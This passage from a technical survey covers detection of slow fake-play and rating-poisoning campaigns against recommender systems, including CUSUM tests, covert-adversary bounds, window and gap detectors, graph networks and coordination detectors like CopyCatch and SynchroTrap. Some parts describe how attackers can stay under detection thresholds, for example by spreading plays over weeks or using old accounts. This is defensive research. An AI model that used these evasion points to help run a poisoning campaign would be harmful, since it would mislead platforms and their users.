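| Growth in fake plays per day | k = 0.25, h = 17.7 | k = 0.5, h = 9.65 | k = 1, h = 4.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 32 | 30 | 34 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 94 | 131 |

For the running example, k = 0.5 is slightly better than 0.25, because by the time of the alarm the excess has grown well beyond half a standard deviation. For the slowest campaign, k = 0.25 raises the alarm ten days sooner. An operator who doesn't know what growth to expect can run two sums with different allowances, but this can produce up to twice as many false alarms.

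The choice of signal can matter more than any of these settings. If all the attacker's accounts are new, the campaign's effect on the count of plays from accounts less than 90 days old grows by 0.22 standard deviations a day. With the stricter threshold of 17.7, CUSUM raises an alarm on day 14, after 315 fake plays and before displacement reaches the tolerable limit at either memory length.

### What fraction of the alarms are real

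An operator can't tell from the average run length how many alarms are real. If the test raises one false alarm a day across a catalogue and detects one campaign every ten days, ten of every eleven alarms are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that setting the run length separately for each stream of data approximately controls the number of false alarms in a given period. An operator needs a different method to control the false discovery rate, which is the fraction of alarms that are false.

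Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a test with a finite average run length cannot also limit the worst-case false discovery rate. Such a test will eventually raise an alarm even if no item has changed. If the operator reports the flagged items at that moment, all of them are false discoveries, so the worst-case rate is 100 per cent however long the average run length.

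Their compromise lets the limit on the false discovery rate grow in proportion to the expected monitoring time. An operator who accepts 10 per cent false discoveries over an expected 60 days sets the limit at 0.1/60 per day, and may then report at any time, provided the expected monitoring time is no more than 60 days. The method combines the evidence from all items, so when several items have strong evidence, each needs less to be reported. The data from different items need not be independent, provided that each item's test remains valid when the operator uses data from all the items to decide when to stop.

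Such a guarantee delays detection. With 100,000 songs and k = 0.25, a single target would need a CUSUM of about 36 before the operator could report it, which the running example reaches on day 43. If ten songs had the same amount of evidence, each would need about 31, which they would reach on day 40. An operator who can check alarms with little effort may do better with a lower threshold and a daily limit on cases, reviewing the highest sums first. One who automatically removes songs or suspends accounts has more reason to wait for stronger evidence.

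### Correlated and seasonal data

These run lengths assume that each day's noise is independent of the last. In practice, a song that does unusually well on Monday will often do well on Tuesday too. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM with a nominal run length of 200 had an actual run length of 38 when each value carried over half of the previous day's deviation. If even a fifth of each day's deviation carries over, the 740-day run length in the running example falls to roughly 200 days, and the 136 false alarms a day rise to about 500.

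The standard remedy is to predict each day's value from earlier ones and run CUSUM on the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection, because the model uses yesterday's high count to predict today's. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, an extra play every day adds only about half a play to each prediction error, while the standard deviation of the errors is just 13 per cent lower than that of the daily values. With the original k and h, the alarm moves from day 23 to day 31, because correlated data contain less evidence than the same number of independent observations. The operator should fit the prediction model to data from before the period under test, since a model that is repeatedly refitted can learn the campaign's growth as normal.

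Weekly cycles cause a different error. If a song gets 100 extra plays on each weekend day and 40 fewer on each weekday, its weekly average is unchanged, but CUSUM rises by about 2.8 every weekend before falling back during the week. That rise is more than a third of a threshold of 8. Subtracting a separate expected value for each day of the week removes this pattern. Longer seasons need the seasonal references described earlier. The test cannot distinguish a lasting genuine rise from a campaign, and a genuine rise of 5 per cent would trigger an alarm in 14 days.

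Small errors in the expected value have a large effect on the run length. An average taken over 28 clean days has a standard error of 11 plays, or 0.19 standard deviations. If the average is too low by that amount, every normal day appears to have a small excess, and the run length falls from 740 days to about 126. If it is too high by that amount, the run length rises to about 8,000 days, and detection comes about four days later. In a large catalogue, songs whose averages happen to be too low will therefore cause most of the false alarms. A longer reference period reduces this error but gives genuine interest more time to change.

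For these reasons, operators shouldn't set h from the formula alone. They can run the test on past data, or on simulated data with the same correlation and weekly pattern, and adjust h until the number of alarms is acceptable. If the past data contain campaigns that nobody noticed, this method sets h too high.

### Drift that window comparisons cannot detect

A drift test can miss some changes even without noise. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) study detectors that compare pairs of windows. They first assume unlimited data, so that any difference between two windows is detectable. Under this assumption, they prove that a change escapes detection if and only if its effects average out to the same distribution in both windows of every pair the detector compares. If the detector's measure of difference is sound, the changes it misses therefore depend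 only on the choice of windows.

Three common designs have predictable blind spots. A test that compares two neighbouring sliding windows cannot detect a pattern that repeats exactly once per window length. A test with a fixed reference also misses such patterns, but only when their average equals that of the reference. A test with a growing reference misses changes only if they finish before monitoring begins and the data then stay constant at the earlier average. In experiments on artificial data, with 500 runs per setup, the results matched these predictions in all but one case.

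The steady rise caused by slow poisoning is outside all of these blind spots, so all three designs would detect it with unlimited data. The seven-day comparison in the running example fails because an expected z-score of 0.65 is too small to distinguish from noise. Comparison against a clean fixed reference would also eventually detect any campaign that raises a song's average plays. The theorem is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a detector than for estimating how much a slow campaign could achieve.

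The remedy is to combine detectors with different windows. A change then goes undetected only if it lies in the blind spots of all of them, so detectors with no blind spot in common will together catch every change. Hinder and colleagues also note that tests that check for any change within a single window don't have this weakness. They add that these undetected changes may be numerically unstable, so small deviations could reveal them.

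Missing some changes can also make a drift test more useful. When drift tests were used to find leaks in a water distribution network from pressure measurements, tests with one-day windows flagged the weekends, while tests with one-week windows were unaffected by the weekly cycle and mainly flagged the leak. A music service can likewise use seven-day windows to avoid flagging normal weekly listening patterns, as long as it has other tests for changes within the week.

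### An attacker who knows the false-alarm rate

If a campaign causes a constant shift, an operator can reduce false alarms with little added detection delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the average run length before a false alarm. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, examine what happens when the attacker knows γ and chooses a smaller shift as γ increases.

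For a continuous signal with a constant shift of μ standard deviations per unit of time, CUSUM's performance has an exact formula. Here the sum adds up logarithms of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the shifted process explains the data than the normal one, and h is the threshold on that logarithmic scale:

average run length = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

average delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

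When h is large, eʰ dominates the first formula and h dominates the second, which is why a long run length normally adds little delay. But if μ shrinks as fast as 1/√γ, h stops growing and the two quantities become comparable. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the delay then grows in proportion to γ. At μ = 1/√γ, it approaches 0.56γ. They call an attacker covert if μ shrinks even faster, in which case the delay approaches γ and a real alarm comes no sooner on average than a false one would have.

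Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, extend the result to separate observations, such as daily counts. This is harder because the sum can jump past the threshold and no exact formula exists. They prove that this overshoot becomes negligible as the shift shrinks, and verify the conditions for data that follow a bell curve or an exponential distribution.

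These limits apply to every test of the same data, because CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any test with the same average run length. The theorems are also optimistic for the defender, because they assume a CUSUM designed for the exact shift the attacker has chosen, which a real operator has to guess.

But a covert attacker can do only limited damage. Ramtin and colleagues measure damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the average delay, which gives the total added before detection. This total is limited because a large shift is detected quickly and a tiny one adds little. In both papers, the largest possible total grows in proportion to √γ. It is about 0.77√γ standard deviations under the exact formulas for the continuous case. For the song in the running example, that is about 1,250 plays with a run length of 740 days. With a run length of 100,000 days, it is about 14,600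 plays, but reaching it would take more than 60 years on average.

This total is the right measure for an attacker who is paid by the play, but it overstates the danger to a recommender that forgets old data, because displacement there depends on the attacker's current share. With a run length of 740 days, the shift that produces the largest total would displace the song's average by less than 0.01 radii, well below the tolerable limit of 0.05. On a song with only 4 plays a day, a shift of the same number of standard deviations would displace the average by about 0.06 radii, because the song's counts vary much more relative to their average.

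The theorems assume a constant shift, independent observations and a known distribution before the change, so they don't directly cover a campaign that grows or one hidden within genuine drift. They also apply to only a single stream of data. An attacker could run covert campaigns on many songs at once, and the fake plays would add up across songs even if no song's test raised an alarm. Those plays would still have to come from accounts, so an operator who records which accounts played each song has evidence that the daily counts leave out.

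## Finding abnormal timing in ratings and accounts

Some detectors search a recommender's logs for suspicious timing, either in the ratings an item receives or in the activity of accounts. Most of them are designed for short attacks, so they can be much less effective against a campaign that lasts for weeks.

### Windows of consecutive ratings

Zhang, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2006), in *Attack detection in time series for recommender systems*, group an item's consecutive ratings into separate windows of k ratings and compute the average rating and the entropy of each window. Entropy is highest when every score is equally common and zero when all the ratings are the same. Fake five-star ratings raise the average and, if there are enough of them, lower the entropy.

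A small window gives a noisy average, while a large one mixes the fake ratings with many genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues derive the window size that best detects an attack when the operator knows the number of fake profiles. They also propose a heuristic that adapts the window size, since operators rarely know that number. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series*, object that the method also requires knowing what fraction of the target's ratings are fake during the attack, which is impossible in a real system.

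Suppose 5 per cent of a film's genuine ratings are one star, 10 per cent two, 30 per cent three, 35 per cent four and 20 per cent five, giving an average of 3.55 and a standard deviation of 1.07. An attacker adds 50 five-star ratings, and a detector checks the average over a window of consecutive ratings. While the window lies entirely within the attack, lengthening it reduces the noise in that average without changing the share of fake ratings. Once the window is longer than the attack, the extra ratings are genuine and dilute the fake ones. The best window therefore contains about as many ratings, fake and genuine, as arrive during the attack.

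| Attacker share during the attack | Best window (ratings) | Rise in the window's average | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1.45 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.145 | 3.0 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 0.029 | 1.4 |

The attacker adds 50 fake ratings in every row, but the most spread-out attack is hard to distinguish from chance even with the ideal window. In this example, the best possible z-score is proportional to √(nν), where n is the number of fake ratings and ν is the attacker share during the attack. If an operator chooses a window of 50 to catch bursts, the attack in the middle row has a z-score below 1.

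Entropy is even less useful against a thin attack. The film's genuine ratings have an entropy of 2.06 bits. Entropy falls to 1.64 bits if half the ratings in a window are fake, but it is still 2.06 if a tenth are. The first few fake five-star ratings spread the ratings slightly more evenly across the scores, which raises entropy and offsets the fall caused by later ones.

Fixed windows can also split a burst. If a window boundary falls halfway through the 50 fake ratings, each window gets 25 of them, and the z-score in each is 4.8 instead of 9.6. *A Novel Shilling Attack Detection Method Based on T-Distribution* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) criticises fixed windows for this reason.

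A music service that records only plays has no ratings to average, but it could apply the same method to another measure, such as the fraction of listeners who finish each song.

### Dividing an item's history at its longest gaps

Gao and colleagues derive interval boundaries from the data instead of choosing a window size. They plot the time gaps between an item's successive ratings in order and draw a straight line from the first gap to the last. The gap furthest above this line becomes a dividing point. They repeat this on each side until no gap is above its line and the gaps inside each interval are short compared with those at its ends. A burst of ratings usually gets its own interval because the gaps on either side of it are longer.

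A chi-squared test then checks whether the scores in an interval are distributed differently from the item's other ratings. For each score from one to five, the test squares the difference between the actual count and the count expected if the distributions were the same, then divides by the expected count. It then adds up the results. With five possible scores, a total above 9.49 occurs by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

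Gao and colleagues tested this method on MovieLens data from 943 users. It detected fewer than 45 per cent of attacks in which five fake profiles promoted a film, more than 70 per cent with ten profiles, and more than 80 per cent with 25. It did better on films with at least 20 ratings, detecting over 90 per cent of attacks once the fake profiles equalled 3 per cent of users.

With the same settings, the method wrongly flagged between 5.5 and 9 per cent of normal intervals. If false alarms are independent, an item with 20 normal intervals has about a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, even at the lower rate. An operator with a large catalogue would need a much higher threshold and would therefore detect fewer attacks.

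Gao and colleagues assume that costs force attackers to finish quickly. This is doubtful when accounts are automated, since Michael Smith allegedly kept his automated accounts running for years. In a slow campaign, the gaps between ratings give little indication of where to divide an item's rating history. If attackers submit 10 per cent of the ratings, the average gap is only 10 per cent shorter than normal, while the gaps between independent ratings have a standard deviation as large as their average. On a busy item, the longest gaps probably come at night, so dividing the history at those gaps would just split it into days.

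The chi-squared test is also weak on such intervals. In the film example, an ordinary interval of 50 ratings, five of them fake, gives a statistic of about 6 on average, compared with 4 when there is no attack. Both averages are below the threshold of 9.49. A burst of 50 fake ratings in an interval with no other ratings gives about 200.

Later methods mostly keep the same assumption. *Abnormal Item Detection Based on Time Window Merging for Recommender Systems* starts with small windows and merges them into longer suspicious intervals. Merging helps with long attacks only if the small windows already look unusual. Yuan and colleagues state explicitly that their method requires short, dense attacks. They use a version of the t-test, which suits small samples, to compare intervals, and then try to identify the individual fake ratings. When the attack promotes an item, they treat every rating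 above the average of an abnormal interval as fake.

This rule works well only if nearly all the high ratings in the interval are fake. In the film example, if attackers submit 10 per cent of the ratings in the interval, about 60 per cent of the ratings there have four or five stars. The rule would label all of these high ratings fake, although five out of six are genuine.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Shilling attack detection for recommender systems based on credibility of group users*, find suspicious periods in an item's ratings and then examine the group of accounts that rated it in those periods. If the period is a short burst, most of these accounts may be fake. In the running example, the suspicious period would last for weeks and include thousands of genuine listeners, so the operator needs other evidence about the accounts.

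### Attacks that last for months

In *Temporal Defences for Robust Recommendations*, Lathia, Hailes and Capra (2010) tested longer attacks. They simulated a recommender that learned from Netflix ratings and updated every week, and added 100 fake accounts that gave random ratings. When the accounts submitted all their ratings in one week, the attack had no effect if the recommender ignored a new account's ratings until the account returned in a later week. This rule also made predictions slightly more accurate in some weeks before the attack, presumably because people who rate once and never return add noise.

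An attacker can evade this rule by having the fake accounts return in later updates. Lathia and colleagues therefore tested attacks that spread the same number of fake ratings over 10, 20, 50 or 100 updates. Longer attacks changed the average prediction error less, because more genuine ratings arrived in the meantime. This agrees with the moving-average model, in which the attacker's share of the ratings limits the attack's effect. But these attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy, and a campaign to promote one rarely rated item can supply a large share of that item's ratings for months.

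Lathia and colleagues then built three monitors. The first tracks the average number of ratings per active user, and the second tracks how many users are unusually busy and how much they rate. Neither would detect the campaign in the running example, where each account plays the target about once a week and need not be busier than a normal listener.

The third monitor flags an item if, in the same week, it gets more ratings than average, the mean of those ratings is unusual compared with other items, and that mean differs from the item's own past mean by nearly two stars. When many fake accounts rated the target together, this monitor found about 99 per cent of attacks, and about 70 per cent of the items it flagged were real targets.

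A slow campaign can hardly meet the last condition. For a film that averages 2.5 stars, about 80 per cent of the week's ratings would have to be fake five-star ratings to raise that week's mean by two stars. If 10 per cent are fake, the mean rises by a quarter of a star. Lathia and colleagues also assumed that each account works at a roughly constant rate. They left the study of attackers who gradually change their rate for future work.

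Few studies have examined attacks that build up over time. Kim and Choi (2025) say that earlier studies of sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next action from the order of previous ones, overlook cumulative effects. They simulated a growing number of malicious users in two datasets and found that accuracy fell markedly. At high injection rates, recommendations also became less varied.

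### Adding up scores from successive profiles

A test on accounts can combine evidence from many items. Aktukmak, Yilmaz and Uysal (2021), in *Sequential Attack Detection in Recommender Systems*, score newly created profiles in sequence. They first fit a latent variable model, which describes each user by hidden numbers that account for both the user's ratings and attributes such as age and gender. They fit the model with variational EM, which alternates between estimating these numbers and estimating how they relate to the data.

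The system then computes a single score from each new profile's hidden numbers. A test similar to CUSUM adds up the scores, so many slightly unusual profiles can trigger an alarm even if none would alone. This makes the method more promising for detecting slow poisoning than judging each profile separately.

On three real datasets, it outperformed existing methods at both identifying fake profiles and detecting attacks in sequence. Aktukmak's doctoral dissertation, *Multimodal Data Fusion and Attack Detection in Recommender Systems*, also reports an advantage over methods that use only rating patterns. But if users state their own age and gender, attackers can choose plausible values.

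The detection delay depends on how many genuine users register each day. Suppose the attacker in the running example registers ten accounts a day, with scores averaging two standard deviations above those of genuine users. The fake accounts then add 20 to each day's total score. If 2,000 genuine users also register each day, the total has a standard deviation of about 45, so the fake accounts raise it by about 0.45 standard deviations. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 takes about 41 days to raise an alarm, by which time the attacker has registered about 410 accounts. With 200 genuine registrations a day, the alarm comes after about 7 days and 70 fake accounts.

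This test does not need a separate sum for each song, so these settings give about one false alarm every two years for the whole platform, instead of 136 a day across 100,000 songs. However, the alarm doesn't identify the target item, and a genuine change in who is registering, such as after a launch in a new country, could also set it off.

Attackers can avoid a test on new profiles by using old accounts, as the network in the Romanian allegations did. An operator could instead score every account that has recently changed its behaviour, but this would add many more genuine users and reduce the campaign's share of the accounts tested. New accounts are also hard to score early, because two or three plays provide little data.

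### A graph with times on its edges

*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) combines timing with ratings and review text in one neural network. It represents a platform as a graph whose nodes are users, reviews and items. Edges, each with a timestamp, connect users to the reviews they wrote, reviews to the items they are about, and users to the items they rated.

The main part of the network updates each node's vector twice, using information from its neighbours. It learns how much weight to give each neighbour, with separate parameters for each kind of node and edge. The time between connected events also affects the weights, so the network can learn to treat closely spaced actions as suspicious. Another part combines the resulting user vector with vectors for the user's review text and the item descriptions.

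TH-GNN uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to analyze the gaps between each user's successive reviews. The network uses the logarithm of each gap in seconds, so the difference between one minute and two matters about as much as the difference between one week and two. The final part of TH-GNN combines all this into a score between 0 and 1 and labels the user fake if the score is above 0.5.

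Swarup and colleagues tested TH-GNN on film, book, clothing and business reviews, with five kinds of attack. The fake profiles equalled 0.5, 1 or 5 per cent of users. The main measure was F1, which combines precision, the fraction of flagged accounts that are fake, with the detection rate, the fraction of fake accounts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

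The average F1 was 0.870. It was 0.825 against profiles written by language-model agents, compared with 0.716 for SemanticShield, a detector based on review text.

The timing information appeared to help most. In tests with 1 per cent fake profiles, removing both the edge times and the recurrent network reduced F1 from 0.872 to 0.821 and raised the false-alarm rate from 4.1 to 6.5 per cent. Removing the text instead reduced F1 to 0.839. Swarup and colleagues removed the two timing components together, so it's unclear which was responsible.

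It also doesn't show that TH-GNN can detect slow poisoning. Swarup and colleagues describe the campaigns as bursts and coordinated waves, and no experiment compares a campaign that lasts weeks with one that lasts hours. They don't explain how they chose the times of the fake actions. At least two of the attack methods generate only ratings, so the times must have come from another source, and how useful the timing signal is depends on how realistic those times were. Swarup and colleagues call the "flat injection timeline" of the simpler attacks distinctive, but a real attacker could choose a different timeline.

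In the running example, the time gaps within each account may look ordinary. The recurrent network processes one user at a time, so any evidence of coordination would have to come from the graph.

The size of the fake profiles raises another doubt. Each can rate up to 10 per cent of the catalogue, which is 15,200 items in the book data, while the average genuine user reviewed about nine. Profiles that rated that many items would be easy to find by counting each account's ratings. Even if they made up only 0.5 per cent of users, they would supply about eight times as many ratings as all the genuine users together.

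Swarup and colleagues acknowledge that the detector needs a timestamp for every event and periodic retraining as language models improve. They leave to future work two problems that an operator defending an online recommender against slow poisoning has to deal with: attackers who deliberately disguise their timing, and scoring profiles as reviews arrive.

### How many flagged accounts are fake

Against the language-model profiles, TH-GNN detected about 83 per cent of fake accounts and wrongly flagged 4.4 per cent of genuine ones. On a platform with 100,000 accounts, 500 of them fake, it would flag 415 fake accounts and 4,378 genuine ones, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged accounts would be fake.

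The table gives the results for other levels, assuming the same two rates.

| Fake accounts as a share of all accounts | Fake accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 42 | 4,398 | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 415 | 4,378 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 1% | 830 | 4,356 | 16% | 0.27 |
| 5% | 4,150 | 4,180 | 50% | 0.62 |
| 19% | 15,770 | 3,564 | 82% | 0.82 |

These F1 values are far below the 0.806 that Swarup and colleagues report against the language-model attack with 0.5 per cent fake profiles in the film data. A detector with an 83 per cent detection rate could reach 0.806 only by wrongly flagging no more than about 0.12 per cent of genuine accounts. The 4.4 per cent rate is nearly 40 times as high.

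The main results are averages over three attack levels, so the detection and false-alarm rates at the 0.5 per cent level could differ from them. But the tests with components removed used only the 1 per cent level, and their figures are also inconsistent. A detection rate of 89.6 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4.1 per cent should give an F1 of about 0.30, not the reported 0.872.

The reported figures would be consistent if about a fifth of the test accounts were fake. This could happen if the researchers tested the detector on all the fake profiles and only a sample of the genuine ones, but the paper describes no such sample. If they did, the reported F1 values overstate how well the detector would do at the stated attack levels.

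Other results are also hard to explain. The film data contain no review text, and Swarup and colleagues say that SemanticShield performs no better than chance without it. Yet they report that SemanticShield detected 75 per cent of the language-model profiles in these data, with a false-alarm rate under 10 per cent. Each combination of detector and attack also has the same false-alarm rate, to a tenth of a percentage point, on all four datasets, although the datasets differ greatly in size and density. Until someone reproduces the results and publishes the underlying counts, they are weak evidence for how well TH-GNN works.

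The base-rate problem would remain even if both rates were accurate. In the running example, 600 fake accounts on a service with 1.2 million users are 0.05 per cent of the total. The detector would flag about 500 of the fake accounts and about 53,000 genuine users. For half of the flagged accounts to be fake, it could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine user in 2,400.

Raising the score threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more fake accounts. The operator can often do better by first using an item test to choose which accounts to examine. Suppose CUSUM flags the song, and 20,000 genuine users and all 600 fake accounts have played it during the suspicious period. Fake accounts make up 2.9 per cent of this group. If the detector has the same error rates in this group, it flags about 500 fake accounts and 880 genuine ones, which raises the precision from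 under 1 per cent to 36 per cent. Genuine fans of the song may resemble the fake accounts more than other users do, so the precision could be lower. The operator can then look for similarities between the flagged accounts that a shared interest in the song would not explain.

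## Finding accounts that act together over weeks

Accounts that one attacker controls follow the same plan and usually share a limited supply of devices and networks. Source-activity correlation measures whether different accounts, devices or networks act on the same items at similar times more often than chance would predict. A platform can apply it to all accounts, or only to the listeners of a song that a drift test has already flagged.

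### From a log of actions to groups of accounts

The procedure has six steps:

1. Record each action with its account, item, time and source, such as the device or network address.
2. For each pair of accounts, count the matches, meaning actions on the same item (or from the same source) within a chosen time window.
3. Correct the counts for popularity, since many unrelated people play a hit in the same week.
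4. Link two accounts if they match more often than chance can explain.
5. Extract groups of accounts from the resulting network of links.
6. Have someone review each group, including evidence that the earlier steps did not use, such as usernames and registration dates.

The time window should suit the pace of the campaign. A one-hour window can catch accounts that all act within minutes of each other. To detect slow poisoning, the operator needs a window of a day or a week and has to add up matches over many weeks.

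### How many matches are too many

Suppose a platform has 10,000 equally popular items, and two unrelated accounts each act on 20 of them a week. On average, they will have 20 × 20/10,000 = 0.04 items in common each week, or 0.32 over eight weeks. If matches are rare independent events, the probability of eight or more matches in those eight weeks is about 2 in a billion.

That sounds conclusive, but a million accounts form 500 billion pairs. About 1,000 of those pairs would reach eight matches by chance.

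| Matches required in eight weeks | Pairs linked by chance | Chance links per account |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 million | 21 |
| 6 | 570,000 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 26,000 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1 | practically 0 |

Groups are much stronger evidence than pairs. With a threshold of eight, the 1,000 chance links are spread over a million accounts, so two links rarely share an account. We would expect only one or two chains of three accounts, and there is less than a 1 per cent chance of any connected group of four. The chance of three accounts all matching each other is below one in a million. It is therefore worth investigating a dozen linked accounts but not a single pair.

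This advantage disappears if the threshold is too low. At six matches, each account has about one chance link, enough for random links to start joining accounts into very large groups. At five, nearly all of the million accounts would form a single group. An operator who needs a low threshold has to look for dense groups, in which most members match most of the others.

### Why popular items need a correction

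Now suppose that 100 hits receive half of all activity, so each account acts on ten hits and ten other items a week. Two unrelated accounts then match on an average of 10 × 10/100 = 1 hit a week. That makes eight matches in eight weeks the average, when before they had a probability of 2 in a billion. On the other 9,900 items, the two accounts would still average only 0.08 matches in eight weeks.

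The operator can count only matches on less popular items, or give each match less weight the more popular the item is. A common weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of all accounts to accounts that used the item. Among a million accounts, an item that 100,000 used gets a weight of 2.3, and an item that 100 used gets 9.2.

The correction makes a popular target harder to find, and a campaign with only one target is hard to find even without it. In the running example, the number of fake plays grows until each of the 600 accounts plays the song at least once a week. If the attacker spreads the plays evenly over the accounts, two of them would match on the song in about five of the first eight weeks, while two genuine fans who play it every week would match in all eight. If the same accounts promoted three songs on the same schedule, two of them would match about 16 times, which is far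 more unusual. With a single target, the operator has to rely on the filler activity and the sources.

### CopyCatch

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013), an early large-scale system of this kind at Facebook, looked for accounts that "liked" the same Pages at around the same times. It defined this "lockstep behaviour" as at least n users liking the same m Pages, with the likes for each Page falling within one time window. Different Pages can have different windows, so an attacker can't evade detection by promoting one Page in January and the next in July. A looser version requires each user to match on only a certain fraction of the m Pages.

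Finding such groups exactly would take far too long on a large network, so CopyCatch searches from many random starting points. Each search starts with one like and collects users who liked the same Page at about the same time. It then looks for other Pages that these users liked at about the same time as each other, and keeps the m Pages that most of them have in common. It recalculates the typical time of the likes on each Page, drops the users who no longer match, and repeats these steps a few times. Beutel and colleagues ran CopyCatch on as many as 10.4 billion likes.

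They labelled 22 randomly chosen clusters that the system caught in February 2013, and all 22 involved deceit. This is good evidence of precision, though with so small a sample the true error rate could still be as high as about 13 per cent. Only five of the clusters came from fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and four from other malware, stolen passwords or social engineering. Most of the clusters therefore involved methods that can hijack real people's accounts, and hijacked accounts could also get into a trusted cohort.

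Beutel and colleagues also worked out how much the definition restricts an attacker who promotes Pages one after another. With N accounts and M Pages, the attacker can add at most

(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1)

likes before having to slow down. In their illustration, n is 20, m is 5 and the window is a week. With 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages, the limit comes to 5,824 likes out of a possible 100,000. After that, each Page can gain only about three likes a day. This assumes that the system catches every group that meets the definition. A cleverer schedule might also do better, since the best possible one is an unsolved problem in mathematics.

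Of those 5,824 likes, 4,000 go to the first four Pages, which every account can like without forming a group. CopyCatch therefore puts no limit on a campaign with fewer than m targets, and the campaign in the running example has only one target.

### SynchroTrap

A user can like a Page only once but can play a song or log in repeatedly. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presents SynchroTrap, which is designed for repeated actions. SynchroTrap describes each action by its user, its time and a "constraint object", which can be a target, such as the Instagram account being followed, or a source, such as an IP address. Two actions match if they have the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

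SynchroTrap measures how similar two users are by dividing their matched actions by all their distinct actions:

similarity = matches / (actions of user 1 + actions of user 2 − matches)

If two users each log in ten times from one address and eight of the logins match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap counts matches every day, adds them up over a longer period such as a week, and links users whose similarity is above a threshold. Users who are linked directly or through other users form a group. To save computing time, the system compares only users who share an object, such as an address.

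In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than 2 million accounts. Facebook's security team checked random samples of the accounts from five applications and confirmed at least 99 per cent as malicious in each. Facebook's other defences had missed most of the accounts, including 555,000 of the 730,000 that were liking Pages. Nobody knows how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed.

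The high precision depended partly on a minimum group size. Facebook kept only groups of more than 200 accounts, because in its experience almost every account in a group that large was malicious. The 600 accounts in the running example would exceed this limit if they were all linked, but a group of 200 would not.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can spread their actions over more time or more objects. They prove an upper limit on how many accounts can use one object without detection, but for a week divided into one-hour windows the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to be of practical use. They argue more convincingly that spreading a campaign out takes more resources and earns less, particularly when the customer has set a deadline. But an attacker who is willing to wait two months has less reason to synchronise.

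### Coordination networks on video platforms

Researchers outside the platforms use similar methods on public posts and call the result a coordination network. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) analysed about 793,000 videos on the US presidential election that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024. They built a separate network for each kind of shared behaviour, such as using the same hashtags in the same order, linking to the same websites or posting within the same five minutes.

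Each account gets a list of numbers showing how often it used each hashtag sequence, website or time slot, with less weight on the common ones. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Luceri and colleagues then kept only the most central accounts (those with strong links to other well-linked accounts), usually the top 2 per cent. For posting times, they also removed all but the strongest links.

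In the August hashtag network, 68 accounts were all linked to each other. Their usernames began with the same candidate's name, their videos had the same watermark, and they posted one after another, less than five minutes apart. The website network yielded 16 accounts promoting a film in August and 33 in September. Other groups sold political merchandise, copied stock market videos or collected donations.

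A rule that keeps the top 2 per cent returns some accounts even if nobody is coordinating. The watermarks and usernames are therefore better evidence, because the network did not use them. Luceri and colleagues had no list of the true campaigns, so they could not measure how many they missed.

Neither similar spoken text nor reuse of the same person's videos through TikTok's "duet" and "stitch" features revealed suspicious groups, because both are common among ordinary users. Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, had the same difficulty with 24,463 videos from the two weeks before the 2024 European election in Germany. TikTok encourages people to imitate each other, and a trending sound can link videos about unrelated subjects. The researchers compared accounts by music, speech, images, descriptions and hashtags, and found different groups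 with each, so an operator who used only one signal would have missed some.

Coordination can also last a long time. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which published 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026. That averages about one post per account per day, so a typical account's post count would not look unusual. The paper recommends finding out which kinds of coordinated accounts are influential and looking for those first, since checking every account is inefficient.

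All these studies rely on what accounts publish. A music service has less to compare, because a play has no caption or watermark. But it can see devices, networks and private listening, which outside researchers cannot.

### Accounts run by language models

Language models weaken the signals that depend on text. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns on the messaging service Telegram, points out that every message in a campaign can now be a different paraphrase or translation. Detectors that look for repeated wording then find little. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes combining the remaining text signals with timing, by looking for accounts that post at the same times and write with similar structures typical of a language model.

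Accounts run by language models may also coordinate without a script. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 40 ordinary users and ten agents promoting a candidate and a hashtag. In one version the agents knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they regularly discussed and voted on strategy. The agents coordinated almost as much when they simply knew their teammates as when they discussed and voted.

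As the agents became better organised, they re-shared the same posts more often and formed denser networks. This helps defenders, because coordination detectors look for these patterns. But the agents had instructions to spread a hashtag and none to avoid detection, so the simulation doesn't show how visible they would be if they tried to hide. It was also small, with 50 rounds and three repetitions of each version.

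### Pooling evidence that is too weak for a link

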